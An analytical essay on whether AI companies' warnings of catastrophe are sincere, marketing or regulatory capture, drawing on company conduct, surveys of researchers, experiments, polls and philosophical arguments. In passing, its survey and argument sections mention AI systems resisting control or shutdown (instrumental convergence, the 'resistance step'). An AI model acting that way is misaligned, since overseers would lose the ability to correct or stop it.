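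Anthropic's conduct gives Sacks more support. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, a step it could take without anyone's permission. In February 2026 it removed the promise from its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A sympathetic reader will see the same fear of a race that Amodei described in 2017, but the company also gave up the pledge before it had stopped the company from doing anything important. In September, ten days after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Saini and Wang write that it was trying to keep up with OpenAI.

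On the day of the stock market debut, Amodei made a new promise to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to yield to business or political pressure. Public shareholders can't force him and the other founders to break it, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. But the founders will be under a lot of financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of the share sale would cover that first year about three times over, before any other expenses. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for some months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company would still have hundreds of billions of dollars to pay.

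### What the companies asked for and what they resisted

If the capture claim is right, AI companies should support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves and resist rules that expose them to penalties they can't control. Their positions on actual rules fit the second prediction better than the first.

| Rule or promise | What the companies did | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024): safety plans, with lawsuits by the state if things go wrong; the governor vetoed it | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then gave it cautious support | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
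| California's SB 53 (2025): published safety plans and incident reports; now law | Anthropic endorsed it | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Federal transparency and third-party audits (2026): a proposal in Amodei's essay | Anthropic asked Congress for them | Depends on the size at which the rules begin to apply |
| White House Accord (2026): voluntary controls and an outside auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it | The companies that signed, as far as they choose |

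SB 1047 doesn't fit the simple version of the claim well. The bill targeted catastrophes and would have burdened only a handful of rich companies, and three of them fought it. If they had wanted safety law as a barrier against small competitors, this bill would have been little use to them, because it spared those competitors. SB 53 also puts most of its duties on companies with very large revenues.

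OpenAI had changed its approach by September 2026. The day after Coxon resigned, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four pending California bills. Malone News quotes his conclusion: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Lehane may have learned something from the summer's incidents, and he may also have decided that rules were coming anyway and it was better to help write them.

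Critics of Amodei's plan have a better argument about liability, which Townhall notes his essay doesn't mention. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for an audit, but the cost of liability grows with the damage its products do. Most of the big companies opposed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue, while Anthropic supported SB 53, which relies on disclosure with limited fines. This suggests that AI companies, like companies in other industries, prefer the forms of safety law that cost them least, though it doesn't show that anyone is lying about the danger.

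A coordinated slowdown could also help the leading companies, even without a law that burdens small ones. Townhall says that Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta would catch up if only the leaders slowed down, but if everyone slowed down equally, the leaders would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. Amodei's safety argument requires everyone to slow down, because a slowdown that others could ignore wouldn't gain much time. But that would also suit his company best, so we can infer very little about his motives from his asking for it.

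Noah (2026), writing from the left, shares some of this worry in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He thinks Trump is a fool to say no regulation is necessary, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who chooses the auditor

Trump did leave most of the oversight to the companies. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Nvidia signed it, although its CEO, Jensen Huang, had just agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm about AI. The accord probably doesn't demand much, since it suits both people who fear extinction and people who think that fear is silly.

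In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies had become better at searching their models for flaws and marking AI-generated content, but had made no meaningful progress on transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' answers, said it wasn't clear whether they would have done the same things without the commitments.

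Conrad Stosz has the most specific complaint about the new arrangements. He used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government agency that tests AI models. He told the Associated Press that the companies want to set the terms of the audits and choose the auditors, and aren't asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has an interest in the outcome. But Transluce could expect more work under the companies' plan, which makes his criticism of it more credible.

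Public companies normally choose the firms that audit their accounts, but others write the accounting standards, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors. AI evaluation has no equivalent of those standards or that board. Andrew Strait, who recently left AISI, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing whether AI systems are safe and secure.

The evaluators also have far less power than the companies they examine. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to embedding outside assessors. If Balesni and Korbak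 are right, employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, even those embedded in the company.

Sacks and Stosz both doubt that the evaluators will be independent. Sacks, who wants fewer rules, thinks METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Stosz worries that the evaluators won't have enough access or freedom to investigate thoroughly. Someone who expects a catastrophe should be at least as worried, because an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill is more likely to miss the warning signs. Kokotajlo, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of safety is a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of putting it to good use.

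## Surveys and experiments: who shares the fear, and what warnings do to audiences

If the warnings about AI were mainly marketing, fear of catastrophe should be most common among people with a commercial interest in AI. If the warnings distracted from present harms, people who heard them should care less about those harms. Researchers have partly tested both predictions, and the results so far give little support to either. But the surveys include few people from the leading AI companies, and the experiments tested members of the public, not lawmakers or newspaper editors.

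### What AI researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the series, and her colleagues collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

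In the most quoted question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. So AI researchers don't agree that catastrophe is likely, but worry about it is far too common among them to be a fringe view.

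The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but this probably wasn't a dramatic change in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from one to the next. In the 2023 figures that IFLScience quotes, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or higher. When slightly under half of a group says "10% or more", the median might be 5%, and a few more such answers would raise it to 10%.

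The wording of the questions also affects the answers more than it should. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 survey the median estimate was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. Other researchers were asked about people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second estimate shouldn't be higher than the first. The 2024 answers about timing are stranger. The median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect it to be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. The team says it isn't clear why the two dates are so far apart.

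Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. The objection is probably partly right. But the 2023 survey also asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans overall, mentioning extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, and 38% of researchers still gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The framing can therefore change the share by around ten percentage points, but most of the worry remains when the question is less leading.

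The low response rate is a more serious problem, because worried people may be keener to answer. If people who ignored the 2024 invitation were only half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the true share would be about 28%. If none of them did, it would be about 5%. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could only compare groups by what they already knew about the people they had invited, which didn't include how worried each person was. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace complains that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's robustness.

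A group with a much stronger bias is easy to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who came to hear about the subject at Harvard, and their average answer was already 50.5% before the event began. AI Impacts avoids the worst of this bias by starting from a list of published authors.

The answers are also less independent than their number suggests, because researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and a fear can spread through a profession whether or not it is justified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a median chance of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters, most of whom work in other fields, gave less than 0.5%. The experts may have known more, or they may have absorbed the worries of their field. But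 the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI's progress in mathematics, so their lower estimate of the risk is not obviously more reliable.

### Industry researchers and academics

If the marketing explanation is right, company researchers should be more worried than academics, or at least say they are. AI Impacts' headline figures combine the two groups, so they provide only indirect evidence on this. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places from which the team drew its list. The sample therefore probably included few of the people with the most to gain from frightening advertisements, and half of the respondents still put the risk at 10% or more. Researchers also gave a median of 5% in the 2022 survey, which AI Impacts finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the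 wave of company warnings in 2023 can't have caused that estimate.

A much smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), does separate the groups. Its 111 respondents had graduate training or experience in machine learning. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the averages for each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
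|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The industry group was slightly more inclined than the academics to call the risks overstated, the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts. But the averages are consistent with a sample of only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers, and a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance in a sample that small. "Industry" also includes engineers at any company, most of whom have no reason to advertise the dangers of Claude or ChatGPT. The table therefore doesn't support the marketing explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it.

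Safety researchers stand out far more clearly. This isn't surprising, since they chose their jobs partly because they were worried. A critic could add that their careers depend on the danger being real. The same selection affects a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. When the subject of marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious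 of her, since a laboratory pays her salary.

In Field's data, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that the loudest warnings go too far and that the remaining danger still needs work. This attitude may be quite common, since about 70% of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey wanted more priority for research on reducing AI's risks.

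### Ignorance or a different culture

Field mainly asked why experts disagree so much, and his answer is partly that many don't know the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although the resistance step in the safety argument is based on it. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. By contrast, every respondent had at least some familiarity with machine learning algorithms.

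People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The data don't establish that safety advocates could win people over by explaining themselves better. Worried people also seek out safety research and learn its vocabulary, while people who think the subject is silly have no reason to. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded it. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for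 only about 5% of the variation in that view.

Field did run a small experiment that could have distinguished learning from selection. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an explanation of the problem by Stuart Russell and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents trended slightly towards more concern afterwards, with no clear difference between the texts. One short text may be too little to change an expert's mind, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation should have had a larger effect.

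AI researchers also disagree a lot about what to worry about. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but most saw the main dangers in what people might do with AI and how its spread might affect society. Almost half expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample is too small to settle anything, but it suggests that many researchers worry about AI without mainly fearing the machines themselves.

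### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction argument into a formal argument with two premises, so that each part can be assessed separately. The first premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
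- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

According to the second premise, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. This matters because the paper defends the kind of warning his employer gives, though most of its reasoning can be checked without trusting him.

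The authors accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and worried researchers at the same time. The authors are surely right about most of the money, but nobody has measured whether the warnings added a little more.

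They give a similar answer about executives, who have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down the risks. Many academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The record of other industries shows that executives can dominate without talk of extinction, but not that such talk gives them no extra help. An episode from September 2026 suggests that it sometimes does. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded to the latest warnings by inviting the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could "support" their efforts to control the pace of development. However, the warnings were about the companies' own products, so it would have been odd not to invite them.

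The authors have weaker evidence about how companies frame the debate. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and that Google took the feature offline, which they take as a sign that companies do talk about present harms. But Google was responding to a scandal, and such a response doesn't show what a company prefers to talk about. To learn that, someone would have to count the subjects of its speeches and submissions over several years.

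The evidence about politicians is better. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, removing its protections against present harms, but he dismisses warnings of extinction, so they are very unlikely to have distracted him.

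On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. More funding could pay for work on both kinds of risk, and rules for today's systems might reduce later dangers too. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might think this does little good. The paper makes a good case against large-scale distraction but doesn't rule out a smaller amount.

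A panel of experts gives some support to the idea that people can worry about both catastrophic and familiar AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since $100 billion in losses was enough and some hurricanes have cost more. More relevant here, catastrophic and familiar risks both ranked near the top of the panel's concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% of the panel put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, 23.5% the concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation.

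### Three experiments on the distraction argument

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

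Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. After the reading, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

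The first experiment took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading none. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few results will usually look significant by chance, so the last column gives P-values adjusted for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

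| Outcome | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
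| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines shifted people's views of existential risk in the expected direction. Nearly all the figures for immediate harm are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from it. The one clear effect among them is in the first experiment, where people who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm. Worry seems to have spread from extinction to immediate harm, at least a little.

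The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. Its adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, which doesn't prove that there was no effect. In the third experiment, which was meant partly to check the earlier results, the effect was slightly positive. The published figures imply that the two estimates are about equally precise. Their simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, with a 95% range from a fall of about 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. So the experiments rule out a large distraction effect on this measure, but not a small one. The third experiment had no British participants, so the fall could in principle have come from the British half of the second experiment's sample.

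In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. This result should partly reassure critics who fear that the public has forgotten about bias and job losses.

However, rating scales don't make participants choose between the two kinds of harm. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, but a newspaper editor can lead the front page with only one story, and a foundation has a limited budget for grants. The participants also answered right after reading five headlines, while most people have been hearing about AI and extinction for years. The experiments are good evidence that warnings don't immediately make people care less about present harms. But the distraction argument is mostly about institutions with limited time and money, and it could still be true of them.

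### Editors, funders and lawmakers

The best-known attempt to study institutions is a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on for their conclusion. He looked at whether interest in present harms had fallen as interest in existential risk rose, and found that it hadn't. Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady, organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding, and policymakers were still dealing with present harms.

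These are the right places to look, but the comparison doesn't account for ChatGPT, which increased interest in everything to do with AI in 2023. Interest in present harms might have grown by a quarter when it would have grown by half without the warnings. To measure that difference, a researcher would need somewhere that got the technology without the warnings. No country did, but some newspapers may have given the May 2023 extinction statement much more space than others. If so, a researcher could check whether their coverage of biased software fell in the following months. A similar comparison could work for foundations that began to fund AI safety at different times.

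Kayser-Bril claimed for AlgorithmWatch that the extinction story helped to weaken the European Union's AI Act. This claim is easier to examine because the law's history is public. The Commission's April 2021 proposal addressed uses that were already causing concern, such as software that scores job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. The text shows no sign that the statement distracted the Parliament. Members added bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, on some kinds of predictive policing, and on collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The final law kept versions of all three. The ban on emotion recognition at work covers the kind of use that Sharma feared lawmakers would overlook.

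Those who pressed to weaken the EU's AI Act mostly argued instead that the technology was safe enough or valuable enough to be left alone. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published in 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, because they feared for European competitors. People who worried about catastrophe generally took the other side. The final law also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

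Two points support Kayser-Bril's view. First, negotiators spent much of the last few weeks arguing about general-purpose models, and in the same negotiations the Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition by the police. The argument over general-purpose models may have left it with less energy to defend the ban. Second, when the Commission proposed weakening the law in November 2025, it wanted to postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, while the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun that August, stayed in place. This is what one would expect if lawmakers cared more about future dangers than present ones.

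But the Commission gave other reasons for the delay, mainly that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready and that the rules were a burden on business. The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that talk of extinction weakened the law, and much of it points to ordinary worries about competitiveness. Somebody would have to interview the negotiators to find out whether they traded one protection for another.

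### What the public makes of the warnings

Polls show that the fear is widespread. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people must think both that AI is useful and that it might destroy humanity.

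The most informative poll came in September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation. Public First, a research company commissioned by Politico, questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that, depending on the country, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Some 45% to 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems, and 31% to 40% wanted it to continue.

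The pollsters also asked whether staff at AI laboratories really believe that "AI will kill us all" or say so as a marketing strategy. Dima reports that in all six countries more people thought the warnings were sincere. In the United States, 2024 Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call them marketing. Voters have no special knowledge of what laboratory staff believe, so their answers aren't evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. Nor do the answers count against the claim that talk of danger serves as advertising, since an advertisement works better when people don't recognise it as one.

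Support for a pause is more of a problem for the claim. A company that wanted to use fear to sell its products would presumably prefer not to persuade half the public that the industry should stop work. But a warning could alarm voters while impressing investors and corporate buyers.

Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. In Politico's poll, people had to choose between pausing and carrying on. In a CBS News poll from the same month, described in *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. A politician could get quite different ideas of what voters want from these two polls.

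Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, sees the Politico results as a typical technology panic. Dima reports him observing that in every country except Spain, at least a third of people rarely or never use AI. He thinks most people have heard frightening stories about the future but haven't yet felt the benefits, and that experience will calm them down. This may be true of some of them, but it is harder to apply to the AI researchers in Grace's survey, half of whom put the risk at 10% or more despite having more experience of the technology than almost anyone.

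### Do warnings help to sell AI?

The danger-as-advertisement claim holds only if buyers or investors value a product more because its maker warns about it. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment testing this, which is surprising given how often people repeat the claim and how cheap the test would be.

The closest evidence comes from the Zurich experiments, in which existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. That is roughly the first step in inferring power from danger. But someone can believe a technology could cause a disaster without believing it would be good at routine work such as processing invoices. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the second experiment how powerful they thought AI was. Their main article doesn't report the effect on those answers, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether frightening headlines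 made people think AI was more powerful.

A proper test would need people who actually buy software for companies. Each would read an announcement of a new AI model, with the same test results and the same price, and the experimenters would randomly assign one of four endings:

1. The announcement ends there.
2. The company warns that future versions could cause a catastrophe.
3. The company admits an ordinary fault, such as occasional data leaks.
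4. A university researcher with no stake in the company gives the same warning of catastrophe.

The buyers would then say how capable they thought the model was and how they would divide a budget between it and a rival product. The experimenters should carry out a few of these choices, picked at random, with real money, because people are careless with imaginary budgets. They should also ask the buyers whether governments ought to restrict such models. In a second version, professional investors could divide a fund between companies.

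If the danger-as-advertisement claim is right, buyers who read the company's warning should spend more on the model than those who read the plain announcement. If admitting an ordinary fault works just as well, then Olson is right that candour persuades people, and the talk of catastrophe adds nothing. If the university researcher's warning has the same effect as the company's, buyers are responding to the danger itself, and independent critics are also promoting the product without being paid. If buyers come to think the model more capable but don't spend more on it, the claim fails at the last step. Support for restrictions also matters, because a warning that wins a few sales but leads to a strict law would be a poor advertisement.

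The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). A large consultancy or a business school could recruit the 1,600 corporate buyers, though others would find it difficult. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can also check how investors respond to each new warning, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. They should leave out warnings that arrive with a new product or a report of a security breach, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos did, because nobody could tell which news investors were reacting to.

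## Philosophical argument: what a hype critique can show about the risk itself

Suppose an experiment on corporate buyers found that warnings of catastrophe do sell software. Critics would then have good evidence that the warnings serve as advertising, but they would need another argument to show that the warnings are false. Some hype critics offer one by disputing what safety advocates say about AI systems, but many others rely only on the speakers' motives.

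### The origin of a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists later confirmed by other means that benzene is a ring.

A hype critic commits the fallacy by arguing that AI can't be dangerous because the people who warn about it are raising money or have read too much science fiction. A critic can study the origins of a fear without making this mistake. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines why people keep expecting technology to destroy civilisation, whether through nuclear war, overpopulation, global warming or AI. Its author found no such fears in the early Industrial Revolution, and only a faint precedent later, when some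 intellectuals worried that coal would run out. The author suspects a common pattern but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately.

A speaker's background matters when listeners can't check the reasons for themselves. In late 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk mocking the fear of superintelligence, partly by describing how odd its believers seemed. A reply on MIRI's website in January 2017 counted eleven criticisms in the talk that addressed the ideas and eleven that relied on appearances. The reply granted that appearances are useful up to a point. If two people look like cranks, and one predicts that UFOs will land in Greenland and the other predicts AGI, a listener has reason to doubt both. But once the listener has heard good arguments from one of them, it matters much less that he looked like a crank. The reply describes this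 as argument "screening off" authority.

Few people can check every part of the case about AI risk for themselves. Anyone can work through the reasoning in the resistance step, but the capability step partly depends on test results that the companies hold, and most people have no time to examine the rest. They have to decide how far to trust the people warning them, so they have good reason to ask about those people's motives.

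### What a chief executive's warning is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a motive should matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

A listener starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If the danger is real, there is an 80% chance that a certain chief executive will warn about it. If there is no danger, an executive with no incentive to exaggerate will still warn 20% of the time, through honest error. When the executive does warn, the listener's belief should become

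(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26,

or about 31%. Now suppose that warnings are good marketing, so the executive would warn 60% of the time even with no danger. The same warning then raises the belief only to 0.08 ÷ 0.62, or about 13%.

| The executive's situation | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
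|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to exaggerate | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Warnings help sales | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Equally likely to warn either way | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Warnings help sales, but lawyers discourage talk of real dangers | 50% | 60% | 8% | 12% |

A listener who discounts the warning moves back towards the 10% they started with, not to zero. If an executive is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the warning leaves the belief at 10%. To push it below 10%, a critic has to argue that companies are more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. This isn't absurd, because a real danger can lead to lawsuits, as the tobacco companies knew. But with these numbers, it lowers the belief only from 10% to 8%.

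The marketing incentive also makes silence less reassuring, since an executive who passes up a useful warning may simply have a different sales strategy.

The calculation doesn't show where the listener's 10% came from. Someone who starts at 0.1% and hears the executive with the marketing incentive should end at about 0.13%, and can reasonably ignore the warning. So two people who agree completely about the executive's motives may still react very differently to the same warning, because their other beliefs about AI led them to different starting estimates.

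### Price's low bar

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that public discussion often sets the wrong standard for taking a warning seriously. He holds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a rough formula, a precaution that would prevent the disaster is worth its cost *C* if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is the loss. If the loss is a thousand times greater, the same precaution is worth taking at a probability a thousand times smaller.

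Institutions already accept more of one kind of error to avoid a worse kind. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency rooms admit many people with harmless chest pains to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price's example of failure is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether they should wait until April. The company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that they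 estimated the real risk at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the whole species.

Price applies the principle to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment. Price says he isn't taking a side on how dangerous AI is. He argues that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Stuart Russell with the certainty that so large a risk demands, and he calls its attitude "little short of reckless". He also thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on the character of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility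 of the advice. The marketing incentive in the calculation above does bear on credibility, but only for people who have that incentive.

Price helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, who later invested in Anthropic. A critic could reasonably discount Price's testimony for that reason, but *Big bang, low bar* offers an argument that readers can check without trusting him.

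An obvious objection is that if even a tiny probability of catastrophe can justify stopping a project, anyone could block any project by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

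Price accepts this as a reasonable point, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the point isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Yoshua Bengio also rejects the comparison with Pascal's reasoning, in an essay discussed below.

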